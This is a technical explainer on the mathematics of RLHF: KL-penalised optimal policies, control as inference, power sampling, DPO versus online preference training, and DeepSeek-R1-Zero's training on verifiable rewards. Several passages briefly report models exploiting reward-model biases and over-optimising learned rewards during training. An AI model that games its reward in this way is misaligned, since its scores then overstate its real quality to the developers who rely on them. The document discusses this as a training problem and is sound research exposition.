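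For right-or-wrong rewards, *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) shows that the best policy approaches the reference model conditioned on success as β shrinks towards zero. If the reference model is right 25% of the time, then in the limit wrong answers have zero probability and every correct answer is four times as likely as before. This is Bayes' rule for a policy conditioned on a high return, applied to whole responses. But if β is exactly zero, the objective no longer preserves the proportions among correct answers, and training can collapse to the most common ones.

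Nobody can compute the posterior directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. *Variational inference* instead searches a manageable family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Here the family is every distribution the network can represent. Since J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*) and Z doesn't depend on π, raising J brings the model closer to the posterior without our having to know Z.

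Korbak and colleagues see a practical benefit in separating the choice of target from the method of reaching it. If a chatbot swears, either the target allowed swearing or training failed to reach the target, and these problems need different fixes. A developer could also define a target without using a numerical reward, such as one that gives zero probability to texts with swear words and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts.

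They then argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. Their *double dissociation* argument is that maximising reward without minimising a divergence makes the model degenerate, while minimising a divergence works well even without reinforcement learning. Their example of the second case is *generative distributional control*, which minimises a divergence whose first argument is the target distribution and whose second is the model, so it averages over the target's responses instead of the model's own. Its results were comparable to those of penalised reward training. They conclude that divergence minimisation explains the success of RLHF, and that RLHF merely happens to fit the description "reinforcement learning" when the penalty is counted as part of the reward.

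They admit that their account is preliminary. It offers little guidance on settings such as β, and it takes the reward model as given, errors included. It also doesn't explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model in a 2022 RLHF experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues. The formula for π* may partly explain this. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best policy at a KL divergence of D has an average reward σ√(2D) higher than the reference model's. That would account for the pattern if training passed through a series of such policies, which the formula doesn't establish.

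The double dissociation shows that reward maximisation isn't enough by itself, but not that reward is unnecessary. If a developer removes the reward and keeps the penalty, the best policy is the reference model, so training achieves nothing. Generative distributional control also needs some score or rule to define its target. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) makes the more modest claim that RLHF is a special case of a broader family of methods that match a target distribution. Korbak also finds that subtracting a baseline, a technique from reinforcement learning, reduces noise in the other methods of that family.

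### The same mathematics inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers had already worked out much of this mathematics for their own problems. In *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, the policy earns a bonus for *entropy*, the average of −ln π, which is larger when the policy spreads its choices more widely. The KL penalty contains such a bonus:

J(π) = average of [r(y) + β ln π_ref(y)] + β × entropy.

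Penalised training is therefore maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with β ln π_ref added to the reward. In the example with β = 1, the adjusted rewards for A, B and C are −0.36, −0.61 and −0.30. Their exponentials, 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, are the numerators calculated earlier.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews this approach, which is known as *control as inference* and dates back at least a decade earlier. It gives each step an imaginary yes-or-no variable for whether the step was optimal, with exp(r) as the probability that it was. Inferring actions on the assumption that every step was optimal gives the policy. Levine starts from a uniform prior over actions and notes that a developer can put any other prior into the reward. As the weight on entropy approaches zero, the solution approaches that of ordinary reinforcement learning.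 The policy gradient barely changes, since the program only adds −ln π to the reward at each step. For a language model, it subtracts β ln(π/π_ref) instead, and REINFORCE or PPO can then run as before.

The match with exact inference depends on deterministic transitions, which text generation has until tools or users reply. With chance involved, simple inference is too optimistic. It values the earlier bet, which pays 5 one time in ten and is worth 0.5 on average, at

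ln(0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰) = 2.76,

because assuming that the outcome was optimal makes the lucky one seem more likely. A return-conditioned policy makes the same mistake. Levine corrects it by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting inference change only the policy, which again amounts to variational inference.

Algorithms for robots and games also use KL divergences. *V-MPO* (2019) builds a target distribution from the results of the current policy, then moves the policy part of the way towards it under a KL constraint. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) limits how far each new policy may move from the last. Both methods compare the new policy with a recent one, which is updated during training, whereas the reference model in RLHF usually stays frozen.

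Korbak and colleagues present their own account as an instance of control as inference. They reply that the framework doesn't have to be set up so that it is equivalent to reinforcement learning. That is true, but in RLHF it is set up that way, so there the equivalence shows that the two descriptions are related and gives no reason to discard either. The Bayesian description better explains why anyone would want to stay near the reference model. A language model's prior contains nearly everything the model has learned about writing sensible text, whereas in a robot problem with a uniform prior, the entropy term mainly keeps the policy exploring.

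### Sampling instead of training

A developer can draw responses from π* without training the model, by filtering or adjusting its output instead. Korbak and colleagues compare fine-tuning to variational inference, and these methods to sampling, the other main family of inference methods.

*Rejection sampling* is the simplest method. With right-or-wrong rewards, a program samples responses from the reference model until one passes the check. The accepted responses exactly follow the reference model's distribution conditioned on success. A model that is right 25% of the time needs four attempts on average, and one that is right 1% of the time needs 100. For other rewards, the program accepts a response with probability exp[(r − r_max)/β], where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the three-response example with β = 1, it accepts A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C every time. This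 takes 3.7 attempts on average per accepted response and gives the same probabilities as ideal training (0.35, 0.27 and 0.37). The program needs extra attempts and a working scorer for every prompt, whereas a trained model writes a single response.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) use no scorer and instead sample whole responses in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the response and α is usually 4. For the three responses, this raises the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.993, although A has the lowest reward. The new distribution has the same form as π*, with ln p as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1), which is one third when α = 4. The method therefore favours responses that are already likely under the base model, much like training a model on its own implied reward.

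Power sampling differs from the common practice of lowering the *temperature*, which raises each individual token's probability to a power and rescales. In an example adapted from Karan and Du's, one first token leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and another leads to two responses with probability 0.3 each. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling picks the first token 16% of the time, because it compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴. Power sampling picks it 61% of the time, because it compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴. Power sampling therefore accounts for how likely each complete response is, not just how many plausible responses a first token allows.

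No program can add up p^α over all responses, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it and decides whether to keep the new version based on the ratio of the two versions' values of p^α, corrected for how likely the program is to propose each one. After ten such attempts, the program adds another block. Karan and Du compared this method with GRPO models trained on competition mathematics, using MATH500, which tests the same kind of problem, and HumanEval, which tests programming. The scores are the percentages of problems solved with one final answer.

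| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

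On MATH500, power sampling brought the Qwen models within four points of GRPO without using any reward. Low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained. Power sampling beat GRPO by a wide margin with Phi, but this result is less informative because GRPO hardly improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Power sampling also generated about nine times as many tokens per answer as ordinary sampling.

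Later methods are more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution and runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites mainly from places where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain, because rewriting from places where it is nearly certain changes little.

Power sampling does less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling solved 10.0%, the same as standard sampling, while always taking the most likely token solved 11.1%. On 30 problems from 2025, power sampling solved 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for always taking the most likely token. Across the tests, power sampling raised the share of responses with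 no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors probable text should produce more of it. High probability seems to indicate correctness mainly on problems that the base model can already often solve.

### How current recipes treat the penalty

Developers can't calculate the KL divergence exactly, so they estimate it from sampled responses. The simplest estimate is ln(π/π_ref) for each sampled token. In RLHF with PPO, developers usually subtract this from the reward. GRPO instead adds an estimate to the loss as a separate term. The software differentiates this term as if the sampled text were fixed, even though changing the model also changes which texts it writes.

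*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that if a developer puts the simple estimate in the loss, its average gradient is zero, so the "penalty" adds only noise. The gradient cancels for the same reason that a constant reward is uninformative. GRPO uses a different estimate, whose gradient is that of a divergence at each token with the two models swapped, so that the reference model comes first. Training with it was stable, but subtracting the simple estimate from the reward gave better results. For Qwen2.5-7B, the relative improvement averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training subject. With both methods, a smaller β gave higher scores.

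GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reversed order also changes the best policy to β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If A, B and C were single tokens, β = 1 would give them probabilities of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.51. The best policy under the usual GRPO penalty is therefore not quite the Bayesian posterior. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction that removes the bias in the estimate's gradient.

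Many developers have dropped the penalty when training with verifiable rewards. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, leaves it out because such models can end up far from where they started, which makes the restriction unnecessary. Ettinger and colleagues removed it for Olmo 3 and saw neither over-optimisation nor instability. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists several other projects that did without it, though two that kept it also reported large gains. One project, Skywork-OR1, tested both options and found that with the penalty, the model drifted back towards the reference model and its AIME score levelled off.

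An automatic check is usually harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need to keep the language model near familiar text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* accordingly varies the strength of the penalty by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work best for mathematics. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) still penalises departures from the frozen initial model.

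These recipes weaken the first half of the double dissociation, which holds that maximising reward without a divergence penalty makes a model degenerate. Olmo 3 was trained without the penalty and improved. However, its developers stopped training long before any theoretical optimum, and a model can lose variety without losing accuracy, so such training may still tend towards distribution collapse.

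### What keeps an unpenalised model near its start

Even without a penalty, a policy gradient can only reweight responses that the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can move it towards text it would almost never have produced. A model also doesn't have to move far to succeed. Of all the policies that are always right, the closest to the reference model is the reference model conditioned on success. Its divergence from the reference model is ln(1/p), where p is the reference model's success rate, which gives 1.39 for p = 0.25. If the model instead learns to always give a single correct answer that originally had a probability of 0.05, the divergence is larger, at ln 20, or 3.0.

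*The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that each on-policy update has a limited KL divergence from the previous policy, even when β is zero, and calls this an implicit "KL leash". Clipping and small learning rates also keep individual steps small. But the leash doesn't limit the total distance from the starting policy, so many small steps can still add up to a large change.

The need for a penalty also depends on how fresh the samples are. To save time, large training runs often generate responses with a copy of the model that is several updates old. In Shah and colleagues' tests of this, training was unstable without a penalty and stable with a well-implemented one. Regularly replacing the reference model with a newer copy can also close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found in small experiments that GRPO collapsed without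 a penalty when rewards were rare, while adding one kept training stable. Those models were trained from scratch, so the penalty compared them with the recent policy that had generated the data.

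## Learning from preferences without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model directly on people's comparisons, without RLHF's separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented it as an "RL-free algorithm" in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and its success persuaded more people that RLHF had never needed reinforcement learning.

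### From the best policy back to the reward

Under the KL penalty, the best policy is π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. RLHF starts with a reward and trains towards this policy. Solving the same formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

So the best policy and the reference model together determine the reward, apart from a constant. The earlier example with three responses and β = 1 illustrates this.

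| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Best policy | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 |
| Log ratio | −0.68 | 0.32 | 1.32 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The log ratios of A and C differ by 2, exactly as their rewards do. Each log ratio is 0.68 below the reward, and 0.68 is ln Z. Nobody can calculate Z for a real model, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the log ratio in the place of the reward in the ordinary reward-model loss:

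L = −ln[1/(1 + e^(−m))],

m = β ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)).

Minimising this loss trains the language model directly. It needs two networks, the model and its frozen reference copy, while PPO needs four, and the model doesn't generate any text during training. The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β/(1 + e^m). With β = 1, the weight is 0.5 at the start, when m = 0. It is 0.12 for a pair the model already ranks correctly by a margin of 2, and 0.88 for a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the model could degenerate.

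They also proved that the log ratio can express any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. In their tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and dialogue. ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL* considers these small experiments unconvincing, but notes that within months developers had used DPO on Tülu 2, a model with 70 billion parameters.

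### A lower loss without better responses

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.02, and training lowers the chosen response to 0.01 and the rejected one to 0.001. With β = 1, the margin rises from 0 to 2.3 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.10, even though the model now writes the chosen response half as often. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared.

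Developers see the probability of chosen responses fall during DPO, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) explain in *From r to Q* why they should expect this. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the log ratio equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which is zero at the start and negative once the model has changed. In the three-response example it ends at −0.28. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, so those responses then have to become less likely on average.

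For the same reason, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. PPO and GRPO make noisy estimates of the reward of the model's own responses, which is the quantity the developer wants to raise. DPO avoids that noise and can learn from any model's responses.

### The model as a Q-function

The derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action. *From r to Q* derives the same loss token by token, using a *Q-function*, which gives the expected future reward of taking each action in each state. For a small game it could be a table with a row for every position and a column for every move. A language model's logits can serve as such a table, as they do in Li and colleagues' account of pretrained models. With the KL penalty included, the log ratio of a single token is

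β ln(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

which is the token's advantage: its immediate reward plus the change in value that it causes.

Suppose that responses B and C begin with the same token and A begins with another. Under the best policy in the table above, the log ratio of the shared first token is +0.77. The rest of C adds 0.55, while the rest of B subtracts 0.45. The shared token gets credit because it leads to better responses than A, even though only finished responses earn a reward. PPO trains a second network to estimate changes in value like these, whereas a model trained perfectly with DPO would contain them in its own probabilities.

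There is little evidence that real models come close. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on comparisons of Reddit summaries and examined a few examples qualitatively. In one, they gave the model a correct summary of a post about a job offer and a version with a false salary and job level. The log ratios changed most at the two false details and little elsewhere.

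They also tested whether searching for likely text under the trained model finds better text, as it should if log-probabilities encode reward. Keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate (how often GPT-4 preferred the result to a human-approved summary) by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which looks like over-optimisation of a learned reward.

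### Why a detour through a reward model is puzzling

Many comparisons have found that the two-stage method still outperforms DPO. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask how this is possible when the reward model learns from the same human comparisons as DPO. The language model then writes new responses, but the reward model labels them, so this step adds no new human judgments. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, states that processing a dataset cannot increase the information it carries about its source. The reward model therefore can't add to the information about people's preferences in the original comparisons, and it may lose some.

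Swamy and colleagues prove that in an idealised case the detour makes no difference. Suppose that the available reward models are exactly the functions ln π(y) for the available policies, and call the policy that best fits the comparisons π̂. The first stage then finds the reward r(y) = ln π̂(y). The second stage, with β = 1 and an entropy bonus in place of the reference model, maximises

average of [ln π̂(y) − ln π(y)] = −KL(π‖π̂),

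and the best policy is π̂ itself. Fitting π̂ directly would have given the same result. A second theorem covers training with a reference model, where the two-stage method and DPO share their best policies, provided that the network can represent them. Neither theorem depends on how much data there is or which responses it covers, but both assume perfect optimisation.

The assumption about matching classes is less strange than it sounds, since reward models and policies usually share nearly all of their architecture.

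### The summarisation experiments

To test the theorems, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. All runs began with fine-tuning on about 117,000 example summaries. Offline DPO then used about 93,000 human comparisons. For online DPO, they trained a reward model on those same comparisons, from the same starting network. The language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for the DPO loss. The loss and its settings stayed the same, so only the training pairs differed. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries that people had written. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports these win rates, averaged over three runs:

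| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Example summaries only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, from the example-trained model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO did about six points better than offline DPO at both sizes when both started from the same model and had the same number of updates. Extra training doesn't explain this, since a second pass of offline DPO added only 2.5 points.

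The method is online only in a loose sense, because the model wrote all its summaries in one batch before the updates began. Training used the DPO loss, with no policy gradient. The improvement therefore didn't come from PPO or from a continuous supply of fresh samples.

### Explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues object to the common explanation that feedback on a model's own responses is more useful. They argue that this explanation lacks a mechanism, because the labels come from a reward model trained only on the old data. In principle, someone with the reward model could calculate the best policy without sampling.

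Another possibility is that redundant examples make a good policy easier to find, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. If so, more examples should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised the win rate only from 56.1 to 56.6 for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 for the larger.

Reward models might also make better use of varied data, since the human comparisons cover summaries from many sources. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset of summary pairs written only by the example-trained model and labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO scored 56.8 on this data, and online DPO from the same starting model scored 58.8. A round of online DPO after offline DPO reached 65.2, so online DPO still had an advantage. But the gap between the two methods from the same start shrank from 6.4 points to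 2.0, which suggests that the source of the summaries in the offline pairs matters.

The reward models were better even on familiar text, so better generalisation to unfamiliar text can be at most part of the explanation. On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, the validation likelihood of the 1.4-billion-parameter models was 0.593 for the separate reward model, 0.567 for one built from a policy's log-probabilities, and 0.526 for DPO's log ratios.

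The rival explanation that is hardest to dismiss is that DPO can keep the model near its reference only on responses that resemble its training pairs, while online methods apply the KL penalty to the responses the model writes. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. They argue that it can't explain the whole gap, because adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the gap in other studies, and because their own two methods use the same regulariser. The second argument is weak, because if the problem is which responses the data cover, using the same regulariser on different data would still produce a gap.

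### Checking can be simpler than generating

The explanation they favour starts from the idea in computer science that a solution can be easier to check than to find. For example, a *Hamiltonian cycle* is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. The same can be true of learning. A learner can judge routes through a maze using only the rule that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. But to walk the maze, it must know the right direction in each of its squares, and a small set of comparisons won't cover all of them.

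On this account, the comparisons are enough to find a simple reward model that fits them. Training against that model returns only policies that are optimal for a simple reward. DPO instead searches over all policies, including many that fit the comparisons equally well but behave badly elsewhere. Swamy and colleagues prove that if training against the reward model works perfectly, it produces the policy that best fits the comparisons among those that are optimal for a simple reward. Nobody knows a convenient way to restrict DPO to these policies directly.

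This is consistent with the matching classes in the theorem. Networks can represent complicated functions but tend to need less data to learn simple ones. A policy can therefore be much harder to learn than the reward model it is optimal for, even if the two correspond one to one. Computing the Q-function from the policy only takes a logarithm, but computing the policy from the reward requires working out the consequences of each token over all possible continuations. DPO fits the Q-function, so it has to learn the harder function from the comparisons.

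Summarisation seems to have the required asymmetry. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 6.9 billion at picking the best of up to 25 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Making the policy larger, however, did improve the results.

If this is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when checking is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues created this condition in two ways. They limited the summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. They also replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words, in order, a summary shares with a hidden reference summary. A perfect checker for that score would have to contain the reference summaries, so generating a perfect summary would only require copying one out.

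| Task, 1.4 billion parameters | Offline DPO | Online DPO on top |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, win rate | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9 | 23.2 |
| Ordinary summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The advantage almost disappeared on both tasks. A second pass of offline DPO raised ROUGE-L slightly, to 0.358, so the model could still improve.

These experiments are the best evidence for the hypothesis, but they also changed other things. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the offline pairs cover more of what the model might write. In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs were the best and worst of 25 summaries written by the example-trained model. Offline DPO therefore already had the kind of data that only online DPO had in the main experiment. The choice of training pairs would also explain both results.

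The hypothesis also implies that the gap should close once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy everywhere. In the 2025 version of the paper, the gap stayed roughly constant at 10–12 points as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues take this to mean that summarisation needs far more data than they had, which is possible but leaves the prediction untested.

### Ranking without being able to write

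Razin et al. found that a model can rank answers correctly without being able to generate them, which challenges the claim that DPO's log ratios rank responses poorly because the model has to learn to generate them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with the DPO loss on pairs of routes, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. When asked to write a route, the model never produced a correct one, but its log ratios picked the right route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

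This is possible because the log ratio measures how much a probability has changed from the reference model, regardless of how small it is. Suppose the reference model gives all correct routes together a probability of 10⁻¹². If training multiplies the probability of each correct route by e², or about 7.4, and leaves the wrong routes roughly unchanged, every correct route leads the wrong ones by a margin of about 2 when β = 1. The correct routes' total probability is still only about 7.4 × 10⁻¹², so the model will practically never write one.

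Razin et al. instead blame a reliance on particular tokens. Raising the log-probability of one response may not raise the log-probability of a paraphrase, while a separate reward model scores an internal representation that the two may share. In tests on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models were more robust to paraphrased and translated responses. On mathematics and code, the log ratios did as well or better.

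The Hamiltonian result refutes the claim that DPO must learn to generate before it can rank. It doesn't settle whether ranking takes more data when the ranker is also a policy, which Swamy and colleagues' argument requires. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that it can. In their example, the true reward depends on only k of d features. A reward learner that looks for rules using few features has an error of roughly (k ln d)/n after n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n. With k = 10 and d = 1,000, and ignoring constants, DPO needs about 14 times as much data to reach the same error.

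They also show that neither method is better in general, even with unlimited data. If the policy network is too limited to represent the best policy but the reward model is accurate, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, and online DPO may still do worse. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method. If both are limited in the same way, the two methods perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform them.

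### Later comparisons

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) also found in controlled experiments that the separate preference model is a key reason repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline round. To narrow this gap while keeping training offline, Zhang first fits a preference model, then trains the policy on that model's estimated probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels, which reduces noise.

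*CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, instead found that offline DPO outperformed online DPO. Offline DPO improved on the baseline by about 0.6 within 200 steps and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and was less stable. The paper attributes this to online training continually optimising against the reward model's current scores and so learning to exploit its biases.

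The disagreement is partly about words, because the two studies divide "online" from "offline" in different places.

| Method | Who writes the responses | What labels them |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO in Swamy and colleagues | Various models, in advance | People |
| Online DPO in Swamy and colleagues | The starting model, in one batch | A reward model |
| Offline DPO in *CroCo* | The model itself, in advance | A reward model |
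| Online DPO in *CroCo* | The current model, throughout training | A reward model |

The "offline" method that performs best in *CroCo* is similar to the "online" method that performs best in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. Both results favour having a reward model label the language model's own responses. *CroCo* adds that repeating this throughout training can do harm when the reward model is flawed.

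*OffSeeker* (2026) makes a similar choice for agents that do research on the web, where live training is expensive. A fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, and a stronger language model scores the attempts. Pairing each of the best two with each of the worst two gives four preference pairs per task, or about 21,000 in all. Training then uses ordinary DPO on these pairs. Swamy and colleagues expected online training to have a larger advantage on long tasks like these, so directly comparing online and offline training on them would be a good test of that hypothesis.

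A model can't always check its answers well enough to supervise itself. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers to hard-to-verify mathematics problems had limited success, and using its judgments as the reward brought no improvement. The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter judge, which worked better when trained on the small model's answers than on other models' answers. A larger judge also brings in new information from its own pretraining, so the data-processing puzzle doesn't arise in that case.

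### Can RLHF do without reinforcement learning?

A post in ICLR Blogposts concludes from DPO that RLHF is not really online reinforcement learning and that supervised learning can replace it. In RLHF, the model generates the responses and a function fitted to old comparisons scores them, so the model discovers nothing about an outside world.

DPO shows that a supervised loss on a fixed dataset can pursue the same objective as RLHF. The two methods are equivalent only in the idealised case, and in the Pythia experiments DPO did about six points worse. Online DPO closed that gap while still using a classification loss, so the gap is not evidence for reinforcement learning algorithms themselves. The experiments give more support to generating responses from the model and scoring them, which is the trial-and-error part of RLHF, than to any particular way of updating the model afterwards.

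Another problem with the argument from information flow is that it would exclude self-play in Go, a standard example of reinforcement learning. The rules of Go already determine which moves are best, and a program that plays against itself learns nothing about the world beyond those rules. Self-play still counts as reinforcement learning because working out what the rules imply takes an enormous amount of trial and error. A reward model may likewise imply a good policy that nobody can identify just by inspecting the model.

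Researchers disagree about whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning. *OffSeeker* describes it as an offline reinforcement learning method, and *From r to Q* derives it as a form of inverse Q-learning, though it adds that DPO "does not train a policy to maximize reward". ICLR Blogposts also qualifies its own conclusion and predicts that planning and search will matter where a model can get new information from a real environment, such as when it uses tools.

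## Rewards from automatic checks

Training on verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The developer collects tasks that have tests or known answers, and the model attempts each one several times. The program scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. The updated model then makes new attempts.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, drew wide attention to this approach, but OpenAI published few details of its training. The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025. An outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called DeepSeek's R1 work "quite influential" on that year's research.

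### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion parameters. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They used a fixed template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

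The paper's supplement (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) describes the reasoning tasks that DeepSeek collected for reinforcement learning.

| Tasks | Number | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Whether the final answer matches the known one |
| Competition programming | 17,000 | Whether the code passes hidden tests |
| Bug fixing | 8,000 | Whether the repaired code passes its tests |
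| Multiple-choice science | 22,000 | Whether the model chose the right option |
| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | Whether the option or number is right |

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether one is correct.

A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. A second reward, weighted equally, was for following the format, such as putting the reasoning inside its tags. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. Guo and colleagues had seen language models learn to exploit reward models in long training runs, so they avoided using reward models for these tasks.

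At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the attempts at the same question. Training lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%.

The test problems might have leaked into pretraining, because the 2024 competition took place early that year and the base model's training text runs to July. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but according to the supplement, this misses paraphrases. A Chinese olympiad held after the cut-off is a cleaner test, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain most of its ability.

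The model's responses also grew longer and contained more checking. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared in early training and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped. These habits may have started in pretraining, since the pretraining text contained a lot of worked mathematics and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

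### How this resembles AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. R1-Zero also learned from its own attempts, with no demonstrations during reward training, and a fixed rule checked whether each attempt succeeded. Karpathy's objection that RLHF rewards a "vibe check" applies much less here, because an answer key doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the response.

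AlphaZero could learn from random play because random chess moves sometimes beat other random moves, whereas R1-Zero could begin only because its base model already solved some competition problems. DeepSeek's early trials with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models became repetitive as their responses lengthened. Size isn't the whole explanation, since Qwen2-Math-7B, which had specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Its developers had released it before o1 existed, so it could not have copied o1's reasoning.

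AlphaZero also had an opponent that improved as it did, so its games stayed close and their results stayed informative. Self-play gave it an unlimited supply of new positions. A mathematics problem never gets harder, so once all 16 attempts at it succeed, the model learns nothing from it under GRPO. Developers therefore have to keep finding problems that the model solves only sometimes.

AlphaZero searched ahead before each move and trained its network to imitate the result of the search. DeepSeek tried a similar tree search on language and abandoned it. A text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and when the researchers limited how many could be explored, the search got stuck on poor solutions. The search also needed a network to score unfinished answers, which the researchers found hard to train.

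### From one experiment to a full pipeline

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable assistant, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. Fine-tune the base model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning, most of them rewritten from R1-Zero's correct answers.
2. Train on verifiable rewards, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
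3. Use the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, add 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tune on the whole set.
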